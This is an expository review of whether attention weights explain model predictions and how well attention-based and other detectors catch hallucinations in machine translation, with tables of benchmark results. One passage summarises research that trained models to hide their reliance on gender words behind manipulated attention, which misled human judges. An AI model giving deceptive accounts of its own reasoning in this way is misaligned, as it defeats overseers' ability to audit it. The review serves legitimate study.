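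The weak result has other plausible explanations. A good summary should leave out most of its source, so attention far from uniform is not suspicious in itself. The test summaries also came from the AggreFact benchmark. According to *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022), AggreFact pools nine earlier data sets covering a range of summarisation models, so T5-base would have processed mostly other models' summaries by forced decoding. Its attention may not resemble that of the model that made the mistake.

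## Whether attention shows what the model relies on

Attention can be useful for detecting bad translations without explaining them, because a detector only needs a score that is usually higher for bad translations than for good ones, whatever the reason. To explain a translation, the weights must reflect what produced its words. For example, if *Katze* has 80% of the weight when the model writes "cat", then *Katze* should matter more to that choice than any other source word, and changing it should change the output.

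A score can detect errors without explaining them. Suppose a model puts most of its attention on the full stop whenever the source contains words it handles badly. High attention to the full stop would then be a good sign of hallucination, even though the full stop doesn't cause it. But such a detector works only on models with this attention pattern. Training optimizes word prediction and usually sets no target for attention, so the next model may translate just as well with a different pattern. As a small example, the choice of sink varied between random starts in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's models. A score that measured how much a model actually relies on the source would probably have a better chance of working on a new model.

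### The experiments that started the dispute

If attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both conditions in *Attention is not Explanation*. Their models classified texts, answered questions about them, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Most had a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, followed by one attention layer.

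The study compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly, and the leave-one-out score measures how much it changes when the word is deleted. For film reviews, attention had a Kendall correlation of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were only about 0.1. But when a simpler encoder processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both tasks.

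They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high weight, but Jain and Wallace found that a very different set of weights, favouring "was", gave the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They could find such alternatives for many texts in every data set. The clearest exception was recognising diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change positive predictions.

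The encoder probably explains much of this. A recurrent encoder mixes information between words, so the vector at "was" may also contain the verdict from "waste". In the extreme case, every position has the same vector v, and the attention layer's output is

Σⱼ αⱼ v = v

for any weights that sum to 1. The weights could then point anywhere without affecting the prediction. As *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) sums up the results, the answer to both of Jain and Wallace's questions was largely no. They did not test translation, however, and they acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth either.

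In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ignored the encoder and tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top-weighted sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of documents, depending on the data set, neither removal changed the decision.

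Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. These findings agree with Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders and suggest that attention is a noisy guide to importance, especially after an encoder has mixed information from different words. Serrano and Smith warn that their test would not transfer directly to translation, where almost any change could alter the next word.

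### The reply, and models trained to mislead

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but object to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A binary classifier reduces perhaps 179 weights to a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

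"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several checks. The simplest is to give every word the same attention weight and retrain the model. This hardly affected accuracy on the two news tasks, so the models did not need attention there, and we can learn little from those tasks about whether attention explains predictions. Another check is to train the same model from several random starts and measure how much attention varies between them, which was a lot for patients without diabetes.

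Their most informative check transfers the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the original weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, for four tasks:

| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
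| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better on every task with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do contain real information about which words matter. The last row comes from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. The simple model mostly did poorly with the weights from these models, but the models themselves could classify as well as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its decision. Their results allow that attention may be a plausible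 explanation but give little assurance that it is a faithful one.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily training can separate attention from reliance. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on a chosen set of words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One model had to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender was a strong clue. Without the penalty, it put 50% of its attention on gender words like "she" and "Mr". The penalty reduced this to less than 0.01%, but accuracy stayed at about 96%, compared with 93% when the researchers hid the gender words, so the model was still using them. Three people judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention, and none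 when they saw the manipulated attention.

The same paper includes an English–German translation experiment with a recurrent network and short image descriptions. For each German word, the penalty applied to attention on the English word that an alignment tool had linked to it:

| Attention | Share on the aligned word | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.6% | 24.4 |
| Weak penalty | 7.0% | 23.7 |
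| Strong penalty | 1.1% | 20.6 |
| Equal for all words | 5.9% | 18.5 |
| None | 0% | 14.9 |

Translation clearly passes Wiegreffe and Pinter's first check, since replacing attention with equal weights lowered BLEU by almost 6 points. But translation quality depended little on whether attention fell on the matching word. Even without a penalty, only a fifth of attention was on aligned words, and the weak penalty cut that share by two thirds while lowering BLEU by only 0.7 points.

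The models compensated in different ways depending on their random seed. In the sequence-to-sequence tasks, which included copying, reversing and translating sequences, some models attended one or two positions away from the matching word, where the encoder had also stored information about that word. Others put all their attention on the first position. In a classifier whose encoder could not move information between words, the vectors of the penalised words grew longer, which made up for their smaller attention weights.

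This matters for detection even though nobody trains translation models to fool a detector. Many of the statistics flag attention fixed on a single position, and here that pattern occurred in models that performed well. A detector's threshold depends on a pattern that training can change with little effect on the output.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, later tested whether showing a model's attention to people improved their trust in the model and their reliance on it. They used only tasks where attention correlates well with other importance measures, and concluded that even there it does not work as an explanation. This is a reason not to show users attention maps as justification, but it matters little for an automatic detector, whose output doesn't depend on anyone finding the map convincing.

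### What cross-attention does in a hallucination

The dispute was mostly about classifiers, which produce one answer and may find evidence for it in many places. A translation model has to find different information for each word, so attention has a larger role. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) studied how each part of an English–German Transformer contributes. They measured how often each layer's internal vectors predicted the correct next word, first with all parts working and then without the layer's cross-attention or its self-attention, which draws on the earlier target words.

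In the last decoder layer, accuracy was 68.0% over the whole test set and 55.3% for the sentences that led to hallucinations. Removing that layer's self-attention reduced the gap from 12.7 points to 6.4, while removing its cross-attention reduced it to 0.8. Yan and colleagues conclude that hallucination affects cross-attention most. But accuracy without cross-attention was only about 5% in both groups, so the gap could not have been large. The fifth layer provides better evidence, because removing its cross-attention reduced the gap from 11.3 points to 1.8 while accuracy was still above 20%.

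Part of the problem arises before attention. Vectors for the source words, taken before the first encoder layer, predicted the right translation 39.0% of the time overall but only 28.6% of the time for the hallucinated sentences. The decoder may therefore attend to the right position but receive a poor representation of the word there, which no statistic of the attention weights could detect directly.

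However, Yan and colleagues counted a translation as hallucinated if it had almost no overlap with the human reference. Of 7,883 sentences, 652 (about 8%) met this criterion, probably including some bad or very free translations that were still based on the source. Their results may therefore describe severe translation failure in general as much as hallucination.

### From weights to contributions

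To measure how much a source token adds to the decoder's state, Kobayashi and colleagues combine its weight with the vector it multiplies. With several heads, the vector that source token j adds at step t is

vₜⱼ = Σₕ αʰₜⱼ fʰ(eⱼ)

where eⱼ is the encoder's vector for the token, and fʰ is the transformation that head h applies to it. The length of vₜⱼ measures the token's contribution. Adding up the heads before taking the length matters, because two heads can give a token high weights and still add vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel out.

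The correction makes a large difference for matrix C, the good translation from a model with a sink. The cosine similarity of neighbouring rows is one way to measure whether attention moves. It is 1 if the rows have the same proportions and close to 0 if they peak at different words. For raw attention, it is 0.13 for A, 1 for B and 0.98 for C, so C looks like the hallucination. If the EOS vector in C has length 0.02 and the German words' vectors have length 1, as in the earlier example, multiplying by these lengths reduces C's similarity to 0.16. B stays at 1 because its rows are identical.

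Length is still an imperfect measure, because it ignores direction. Suppose a layer adds the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1) from three tokens. The first two are the longest, but they cancel out, and the sum is (0, 1). Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues therefore measure how close each vector is to the sum. Their share for token j is

cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − vⱼ‖) / Σᵢ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − vᵢ‖)

where y is the sum and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's components. In the example, the third token gets the entire contribution. Yet deleting the first token would change the sum to (−3, 1), which is a much larger change than deleting the third. "Contribution" therefore has no single correct meaning, and different reasonable measures can rank the same tokens in opposite orders.

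A second correction is needed because each source position in the attention matrix is labelled with one word, but its encoder vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence. Ferrando and colleagues estimated that, in their German–English model, only 41% of the contribution to an encoder output vector came from the token at the same position. In M2M, a model for 100 languages, the figure was just over 47%. In matrix A, the row for "cat" has a weight of 0.80 on *Katze*. If 41% of each vector came from its own token and the rest came equally from the other four, *Katze* would supply only about 36% of the source information in that row. It would still be the largest contributor, but by much less than the weights suggest.

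### Poor word links, better evidence of reliance on the prefix

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention is poor at linking matching words but can still "largely explain" what the model predicts. These findings are compatible because the words a model relies on to predict a word aren't always the ones that word translates. When the model writes "gentlemen" mainly because of "ladies and", high attention on EOS is a wrong alignment but a fairly accurate sign that the model relied little on the source words.

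In the best layer for alignment, 60.6% of the errors were links to EOS or the final punctuation mark. To check what the model was using instead, Ferrando and Costa-jussà computed gradients for the earlier target words. "Begin" had the largest influence on "by", and "thanking" strongly influenced "for", although attention was mostly on the sink in both cases.

The phrase "largely explain" overstates this evidence. Most of the detailed analysis concerns a single sentence, and the results for the whole test set mainly show which types of word attend to the sink. The results support using attention to estimate how much the model relies on the source as a whole, provided someone has identified the sink and measured its value vectors. They give less support for using it to find which source word mattered.

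Closer agreement with human alignments would not settle whether attention shows what the model relies on, because those alignments record which words correspond, and the model may have used others. The shares that Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues computed for a single layer had an alignment error rate of 38.8%, compared with 39.3% when the sinks were ignored. The difference is within the variation between training runs, so this comparison doesn't show that the more elaborate measure is more faithful.

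### Tracing a prediction back to the source

Two methods follow the information through the whole network and divide each prediction between the source and the prefix. Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which Voita, Sennrich and Titov adapted to translation in 2021, works backwards from the output. Xu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The predicted word starts with a fixed amount of relevance, such as 1.
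2. Each unit in a layer divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one raised its value. For example, a unit with a relevance of 0.8 and inputs of +3, +1 and −2 passes back 0.6, 0.2 and 0.
3. Attention layers involve products and a softmax, so the method uses a linear approximation to divide relevance there.
4. Repeating this down to the input gives each source token and each prefix token a share, and all the shares add up to 1.

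This accounts for value vectors, mixing in the encoder, and everything else between the input and the prediction. But the results depend on the rule for dividing relevance. The version above ignores inputs that lowered a unit's value, although these can also affect which word the model chooses.

ALTI+, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, works forwards:

1. In each attention layer, it splits the output into one vector per input token, plus the state that the decoder already had, and turns these into shares with the formula for cⱼ.
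2. It multiplies the encoder layers' tables of shares together, which shows how much each source word contributes to each encoder output.
3. In each decoder layer, it credits the cross-attention shares to the source words and divides the rest among the states for the prefix.
4. It adds the source information that those states had already absorbed in lower layers.

The last step can change the result substantially. If 30% of every state in the first decoder layer comes from the source, and the second layer takes 20% from cross-attention and 80% from those states, the total source share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44. The second layer's cross-attention alone accounts for less than half of that share.

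ALTI+ leaves out the final step, which turns the decoder's last internal vector into word probabilities. It can therefore estimate how much *Katze* contributed to the vector that produced "cat", but it can't show why the model preferred "cat" to "dog". It also omits the feed-forward parts of the decoder layers.

### Hallucinations that still use the source

A simple explanation of hallucination is that the model stops using the source and continues from its own prefix. In support of this, Voita and colleagues found that the source contributed less when they gave models random target prefixes than it did for reference translations. However, the models had not written those prefixes themselves. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to testing hallucinations written by a model by inserting an "unknown word" token into the prefix and letting the model continue. When the translation changed almost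 completely, ALTI+ also showed a drop in the source's contribution.

Xu and colleagues got a different result for hallucinations they provoked by misspelling words, changing capitals and inserting tokens in the source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the source share computed with LRP was about 0.1 higher in these hallucinations than in the original translations. A detector that flagged low source contribution would have ranked them as slightly less suspicious than good translations.

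The source still contributed plenty in hallucinations, but a disproportionate share came from the beginning of the sentence, while in the originals the end contributed more. An inserted token at the beginning can't fully explain this, because the same bias appeared when the misspellings or capitals were at random positions. The number of source tokens with a high contribution was lower by 1.05 standard deviations in repetitive hallucinations and 1.13 in fluent ones. Raw attention had shown this narrowing only in the repetitive ones. The contributions also changed less from step to step.

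The conflicting results on total contribution probably depend on how the researchers caused the hallucinations. A corrupted prefix gives the decoder misleading text to continue, and it may follow that text at the expense of the source. When the source is corrupted instead, the unusual input may keep influencing the output without being translated. Part of the disagreement may also come from differences between the two methods, LRP and ALTI+. Whichever explanation is right, hallucinations can occur without a low source share.

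Low source contribution isn't a sufficient sign of hallucination either. In M2M, Ferrando and colleagues found markedly lower source contribution when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. They suspect that the model processes a prefix in a language it handles poorly somewhat like a corrupted prefix. A single cut-off for source contribution would flag many ordinary translations into these languages.

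Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, studied errors that a Romanian–English model made without being deliberately disturbed. They compared 567 translations with very low human ratings, which they treated as hallucinations, with 3,134 that had very high ratings. They measured source contributions with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The contributions were more spread out for the hallucinations, with an entropy of 3.91 against 3.51.

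This result and that of Xu and colleagues can both hold, despite seeming to conflict, because Tang and colleagues used the entropy at each step, while Xu and colleagues averaged the contributions over all steps before counting the important tokens. Suppose a source has 30 tokens. A good translation might draw equally on 3 tokens at each step and equally on all 30 over the whole translation, which gives an entropy of 1.10 per step and 3.40 for the average. A hallucination might draw equally on the same 10 tokens throughout, which gives 2.30 for both. The hallucination's contributions are then more spread out at each step but more concentrated overall. Average row entropy differs from the entropy of the averaged attention in the same way, and the difference remains even with a better measure of contribution than attention weights. The higher entropy may also partly reflect longer sources, since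 Tang and colleagues don't report adjusting for sentence length.

They then tested whether changing the contributions would improve the translations. They continued training the model with an added penalty on the entropy of the source contributions, and compared it with the same model trained further without the penalty. To score the output without reference translations, they translated it back into Romanian and computed BLEU against the source. The score rose from 10.71 to 24.46 on the sentences that had led to hallucinations, and from 35.29 to 44.90 on those that had not. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than a correlation, because the researchers changed the contributions directly. But the large gain on sentences the model had already translated well suggests that the penalty improved translation in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of hallucinations.

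## How the detectors compare on translations judged by people

Much of the evidence on what hallucinations look like inside a model comes from hallucinations that researchers provoked by disturbing the source, the target prefix or the training data. A detector that works on these may fail on hallucinations that occur in normal use. To check this, people must read and label translations. Because hallucinations are rare, researchers must first choose which translations to have labeled, and that choice affects every score they compute from the labels.

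### 3,415 translations out of 1.3 million

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins built the data set that many later comparisons reuse. They trained a standard Transformer on two thirds of a German–English corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for testing. An automatic filter removed test pairs that looked misaligned, which left about 1.3 million. They ranked the model's translations of the remaining source sentences with ten methods, including Attn-to-EOS, Attn-ign-SRC, Seq-Logprob, quality measures, rules for detecting repeated text, a model trained to detect hallucinated words, and a test of how much the translation changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

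The researchers took the 250 translations with the worst scores from each method, plus 250 chosen at random from its worst 5,000 (about 0.4% of the total). Two professional translators labelled the resulting 3,415 translations. They judged 2,048 (60%) correct, 1,073 wrong but not hallucinated, and 294 (9%) hallucinated. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

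Almost all the translations that Attn-to-EOS flagged were correct. Attn-ign-SRC did much better and came second to Seq-Logprob, which performed about as well as COMET even though COMET has access to a human reference translation. Seq-Logprob also flagged nearly all the hallucinations that Attn-ign-SRC found, so the attention statistic added little to a score the model already produces while translating. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins recommend Seq-Logprob instead.

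Seq-Logprob is imprecise, though. In a random sample of 200 translations it flagged, 33% were correct. Other methods were more precise but missed more. A rule that compares how often phrases repeat in the translation and in the source found 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations with no false alarms. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, mostly flagged bad translations, but few of them were hallucinations. Keeping only the translations that both Seq-Logprob and COMET-QE flagged would have lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob caught.

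### How the selection affects the scores

The 294 hallucinations amount to one in every 4,400 of the 1.3 million translations. The real rate is almost certainly higher, because the translators read only a sample of the 5,000 translations each method rated worst, and few, if any, of those that all ten methods rated as normal. A detector's recall on this data is therefore its recall among hallucinations that at least one of the ten methods flagged, which excludes any kind that all ten miss.

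The false positive rates don't apply to ordinary translations either. The 3,121 translations that aren't hallucinations are in the data because some method ranked them among the worst, so they are unusually easy to mistake for hallucinations. A detector that wrongly flags half of them would probably flag a much smaller share of ordinary translations. Precision, however, can be lower on ordinary translations than on this data, because hallucinations make up 9% of the data but probably well under 1% of such a model's normal output.

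The selection also affects detectors unequally. The data contains the most extreme mistakes of the ten methods used to select it, including up to 500 translations with very high attention on EOS, nearly all of them correct. These probably count against any detector that reacts to concentrated attention. A newer method that wasn't used in the selection has an advantage because the data contains its worst mistakes only where an older method made them too. The data also lacks any hallucinations that only the newer method would have found, which works against it. But the advantage is probably larger, because the selection brought in about ten times as many other translations as hallucinations. A new detector's small lead over an old one may therefore be partly due to the selection.

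### Eight detectors on the same translations

Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues used these labels to compare their Wasserstein detectors with older methods and with two external models, LaBSE and CometKiwi, which did not produce the translations. LaBSE turns sentences in many languages into vectors, and the detection score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation. LaBSE was trained to pick the true translation of a sentence from several candidates, which is similar to the detection task. CometKiwi, a newer relative of COMET-QE, was trained on more than a million human quality ratings, including ratings of hallucinations.

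| Detector | What it uses | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-ign-SRC | Attention | 0.794 | 72.8% |
| Wass-to-Unif | Attention | 0.804 | 72.2% |
| Seq-Logprob | The model's probabilities | 0.834 | 59.0% |
| Wass-to-Data | Attention | 0.842 | 48.2% |
| ALTI+ | Source contribution | 0.843 | 66.3% |
| CometKiwi | External model | 0.870 | 53.6% |
| Wass-Combo | Attention | 0.872 | 47.6% |
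| LaBSE | External model | 0.917 | 26.9% |

Attn-ign-SRC has an AUROC of 0.794, but it is close to useless if it has to catch 90% of the hallucinations. It would then flag about 265 hallucinations and 2,270 other translations. Hallucinations would make up 10.4% of the flagged translations, compared with 8.6% if it flagged translations at random. At the same 90% catch rate, the share is 15.1% for Wass-Combo and 24.0% for LaBSE.

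CometKiwi's false positive rate in this table is probably wrong. The same paper gives separate rates for the three types of hallucination, and the highest is 43.0%. A threshold loose enough to catch 90% of each type also catches at least 90% of all hallucinations, so the overall rate should not be above about 43%. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman and colleagues, 2024) reports the same AUROC for CometKiwi on the same data but a false positive rate of 35.2%, which fits the separate rates. If that figure is right, CometKiwi raises fewer false alarms than the attention-based Wass-Combo, which then loses the clearer of its two advantages over CometKiwi.

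### Results by type of hallucination

The overall scores hide large differences between types. This table gives the AUROC, with the false positive rate at 90% recall in brackets:

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-ign-SRC | 0.958 (8.5%) | 0.774 (76.7%) | 0.595 (81.2%) |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.956 (4.6%) | 0.802 (65.4%) | 0.711 (73.0%) |
| ALTI+ | 0.982 (2.2%) | 0.738 (89.4%) | 0.714 (76.7%) |
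| Wass-Combo | 0.966 (3.6%) | 0.789 (64.6%) | 0.857 (41.4%) |
| CometKiwi | 0.878 (33.7%) | 0.818 (43.0%) | 0.930 (23.8%) |
| LaBSE | 0.989 (0.5%) | 0.897 (28.9%) | 0.846 (50.3%) |

Nearly every method, including Attn-ign-SRC, can find fully detached hallucinations. Strongly detached ones are much harder to find with any method that relies on the translation model itself, and Wass-Combo does slightly worse on them than Seq-Logprob. Wass-Combo's overall lead over Seq-Logprob comes almost entirely from oscillatory hallucinations. It might be fairer to compare Wass-Combo with Seq-Logprob plus a simple count of repeated phrases, but Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues did not test that combination.

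LaBSE is also weak at detecting oscillatory hallucinations. Repeating a phrase may change a sentence's overall meaning too little to move its vector far from the source's. CometKiwi, which rates quality instead of similarity, penalises repetition more reliably.

Repetition causes even worse failures in the Romanian–English and Nepali–English data. Attn-ign-SRC had an AUROC of 0.992 for Romanian, where nearly all the hallucinations were fully detached, but 0.287 for Nepali, where nearly all were oscillatory. Seq-Logprob's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.264. Both Nepali scores are far below 0.5, so the two detectors typically rated hallucinations as safer than other translations. Attn-ign-SRC probably failed because, again, repetition adds to the source words' attention totals, and Seq-Logprob probably failed because repeated text is easy to predict, which raises the average probability. LaBSE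 (0.923) and Wass-Combo (0.902) still detected the 30 Nepali hallucinations fairly well.

### Source contribution and sentence similarity

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used the same German–English data to test how well a detector can do with only the translation model. They averaged ALTI+'s source share over each translation and treated a low average as suspicious. They also tried several external models.

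They count 323 hallucinations instead of 294, apparently because they include 29 translations that the original paper classed as ordinary errors. This hardly affects the scores.

| Detector | AUROC, all types | Precision at 90% recall, all types | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
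| Seq-Logprob | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI+ | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |

For fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ was more than twice as precise as Seq-Logprob and nearly matched LaBSE. This is good evidence that fully detached outputs drew less on the source in this model, even though Xu and colleagues found a slightly higher source contribution in the hallucinations they provoked. Across all hallucination types, ALTI+ was no more precise than Seq-Logprob. An average over the whole translation can easily miss a hallucination that covers only part of it. The ALTI+ scores of strongly detached hallucinations fell into two groups, one similar to fully detached ones and the other to ordinary errors.

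The external models differed just as much. Like LaBSE, LASER compares sentence vectors, but it did much worse, probably because its training did not involve ranking translations. The XNLI detector uses a model that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. It multiplies the probabilities for the two directions, from source to translation and from translation to source. It did almost as well as LaBSE, although the underlying model was not designed for checking translations.

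### The same features computed from attention and from relevance

ALTI+ and Attn-ign-SRC differ both in their formulas and in what they measure, so these comparisons change several things at once. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained a small classifier on hallucinations provoked by disturbing the source. Its features were the contributions of the first and last few source tokens and how constant the pattern of contributions stayed from step to step. They built one version with contributions from layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) and another with attention weights averaged over all heads.

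They tested both on natural translations of EU law from German to English and of TED talks from English to Chinese. Of the 423 German–English translations, 189 were detached hallucinations, as were 111 of the 408 English–Chinese ones. As in the earlier study, most of the translations were in the test because an automatic score had rated them badly. The table gives the AUROC:

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
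|---|---|---|
| The model's probability score | 0.377 | 0.498 |
| Classifier using attention | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| COMET-QE | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| LASER | 0.895 | 0.753 |
| XLM-R, trained on synthetic errors | 0.456 | 0.933 |
| Classifier using LRP | 0.914 | 0.965 |

Computing the features with LRP instead of attention weights raised the AUROC by 0.21 for German–English and 0.28 for English–Chinese. So the features were useful, but attention weights were a poor way to compute them. The features that measure constancy mattered most. Without them, the LRP classifier's AUROC fell to 0.766 for German–English and 0.800 for English–Chinese, while removing the other kind of feature barely changed it. For English–Chinese, the attention classifier had a lower F1 score (47.7) than a simple rule that flags repeated phrases (66.9).

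The model's own probability score, which is closely related to Seq-Logprob, did no better than guessing here. Xu and colleagues found that it was sometimes low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made of common words. Legal German contains many rare words, and the model had not been built for legal text. Seq-Logprob's good results on the earlier data may therefore depend on testing the model on familiar kinds of text.

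Xu and colleagues also ran one of the few tests on ordinary text. They translated 10,000 randomly chosen news sentences into Chinese and checked the 20 translations that each detector ranked as most suspicious. Of these 20, 9 were hallucinations for the LRP classifier, 9 for XLM-R and 7 for LASER. They then set each detector to flag 1% of the sentences. The LRP classifier and LASER had only 9 flagged sentences in common, and 8 of those were hallucinations. The test did not include the attention classifier, but its much lower AUROC gives little reason to expect it would have done as well.

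### Eighteen translation directions

HalOmi is the broadest test of whether these rankings hold for other languages. According to Huang and colleagues, it contains 2,865 translations, all produced by the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. Dale and colleagues paired English with five languages that have plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three that have little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). They added Spanish–Yoruba, a pair the model had never trained on directly, and covered every pair in both directions.

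For each direction, they chose some translations at random and others because detectors had rated them as suspicious. They did not use attention statistics to choose translations, so the selection did not inflate the number of correct translations with strange attention. Their score generalises AUROC to several levels of severity. It is the share of pairs of translations with different severity labels in which the detector ranks the worse translation as more suspicious.

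The table sets the German–English AUROC values beside the HalOmi averages for hallucinations:

| Detector | German–English data | HalOmi, 18 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| LASER | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| COMET-QE | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ALTI+ | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| XNLI | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 | 0.53 |

Several conclusions from German–English did not hold on HalOmi. ALTI+, LaBSE, XNLI and Wass-Combo no longer beat Seq-Logprob. LaBSE's large lead over LASER nearly disappeared. COMET-QE, which had been the worst detector in the table, moved ahead of ALTI+ and XNLI.

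The external models did much worse on languages with little training data. For detecting hallucinations and omissions together, XNLI scored 0.79 on the ten directions with plenty of data and 0.52 on the six with little. LaBSE fell from 0.83 to 0.67, while Seq-Logprob hardly changed (0.69 and 0.67). An external model may have had too little training data in these languages to evaluate the translations, whereas a translation model has at least trained on the languages it translates.

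The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model that predicts how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. It had the best average score in both groups, 0.85 and 0.79. For hallucinations alone, it matched the best methods where data was plentiful and beat them where it was scarce. Later researchers have adopted it, including in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), which uses it to collect hallucinated translations for training.

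Wass-Combo's fall may be partly due to the types of hallucination in the data. NLLB-200 ran with a setting that prevented it from repeating any sequence of four tokens, which must have ruled out most runaway repetition. Wass-Combo's main advantage on German–English was in detecting such repetition. But it also scored 0.966 there on fully detached hallucinations, so the missing repetitions can't explain a result close to guessing. NLLB-200's uninformative attention is the likelier cause, since ALTI+ tests for the same detachment without relying on raw attention weights and reached 0.74 on the same translations.

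Dale and colleagues tested whether provoked hallucinations can stand in for natural ones. They multiplied the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, which made the model draw less on the source, and had people label the resulting translations in the same way. ALTI+ scored 0.83 on the provoked hallucinations, up from 0.74 on natural ones, and Wass-Combo rose from 0.53 to 0.61, while Seq-Logprob fell from 0.79 to 0.72. ALTI+ therefore outperformed Seq-Logprob on provoked hallucinations, the reverse of their ranking on natural ones. This is unsurprising, since the intervention directly reduces what ALTI+ measures.

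HalOmi covers a single model and has only 144 to 197 translations per direction. In some directions, as few as 3% of the translations are hallucinations, so a score for one direction may depend on about five hallucinations. The averages are therefore more reliable than the results for individual directions.

### Combined detectors and newer comparisons

Even a weak detector could be useful if it catches what others miss. Himmi and colleagues tested this by rescaling the scores of several detectors and combining them. The table gives the AUROC on the German–English data and on the ten HalOmi directions with plenty of training data:

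| Detectors | German–English | HalOmi, ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Wass-Combo alone | 0.870 | 0.648 |
| Seq-Logprob alone | 0.834 | 0.867 |
| Seq-Logprob, ALTI+ and Wass-Combo | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| External models only | 0.933 | 0.898 |
| All of these | 0.941 | 0.912 |

The three detectors that use only the translation model did better combined than any one did alone, and on HalOmi the combination also beat LaBSE (0.888). Adding them to the external models brought a further small gain. Attention may not have contributed to the gain, because Seq-Logprob and ALTI+ could account for all of it.

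Wass-Combo's 0.648 is higher than the 0.53 in the original HalOmi results, but the two may come from different data. Himmi and colleagues count over 3,000 translations in the ten directions, about twice the 1,537 natural ones that Dale and colleagues list, so Himmi and colleagues may have included the provoked hallucinations, on which Wass-Combo does better. Even with the higher score, Wass-Combo would have to flag 84.6% of the translations that aren't hallucinated to catch 90% of those that are.

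*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026), which studied decoder layers separately, returned to the German–English data but compared attention scores only with one another. Routing consistency scored highest on fully detached hallucinations, at 0.957. Attn-ign-SRC had already reached 0.958 on that type, and ALTI+ and LaBSE had both exceeded 0.98. The studies define the hallucination groups slightly differently, but there is no sign that using all the layers closes the gap to ALTI+ and LaBSE.

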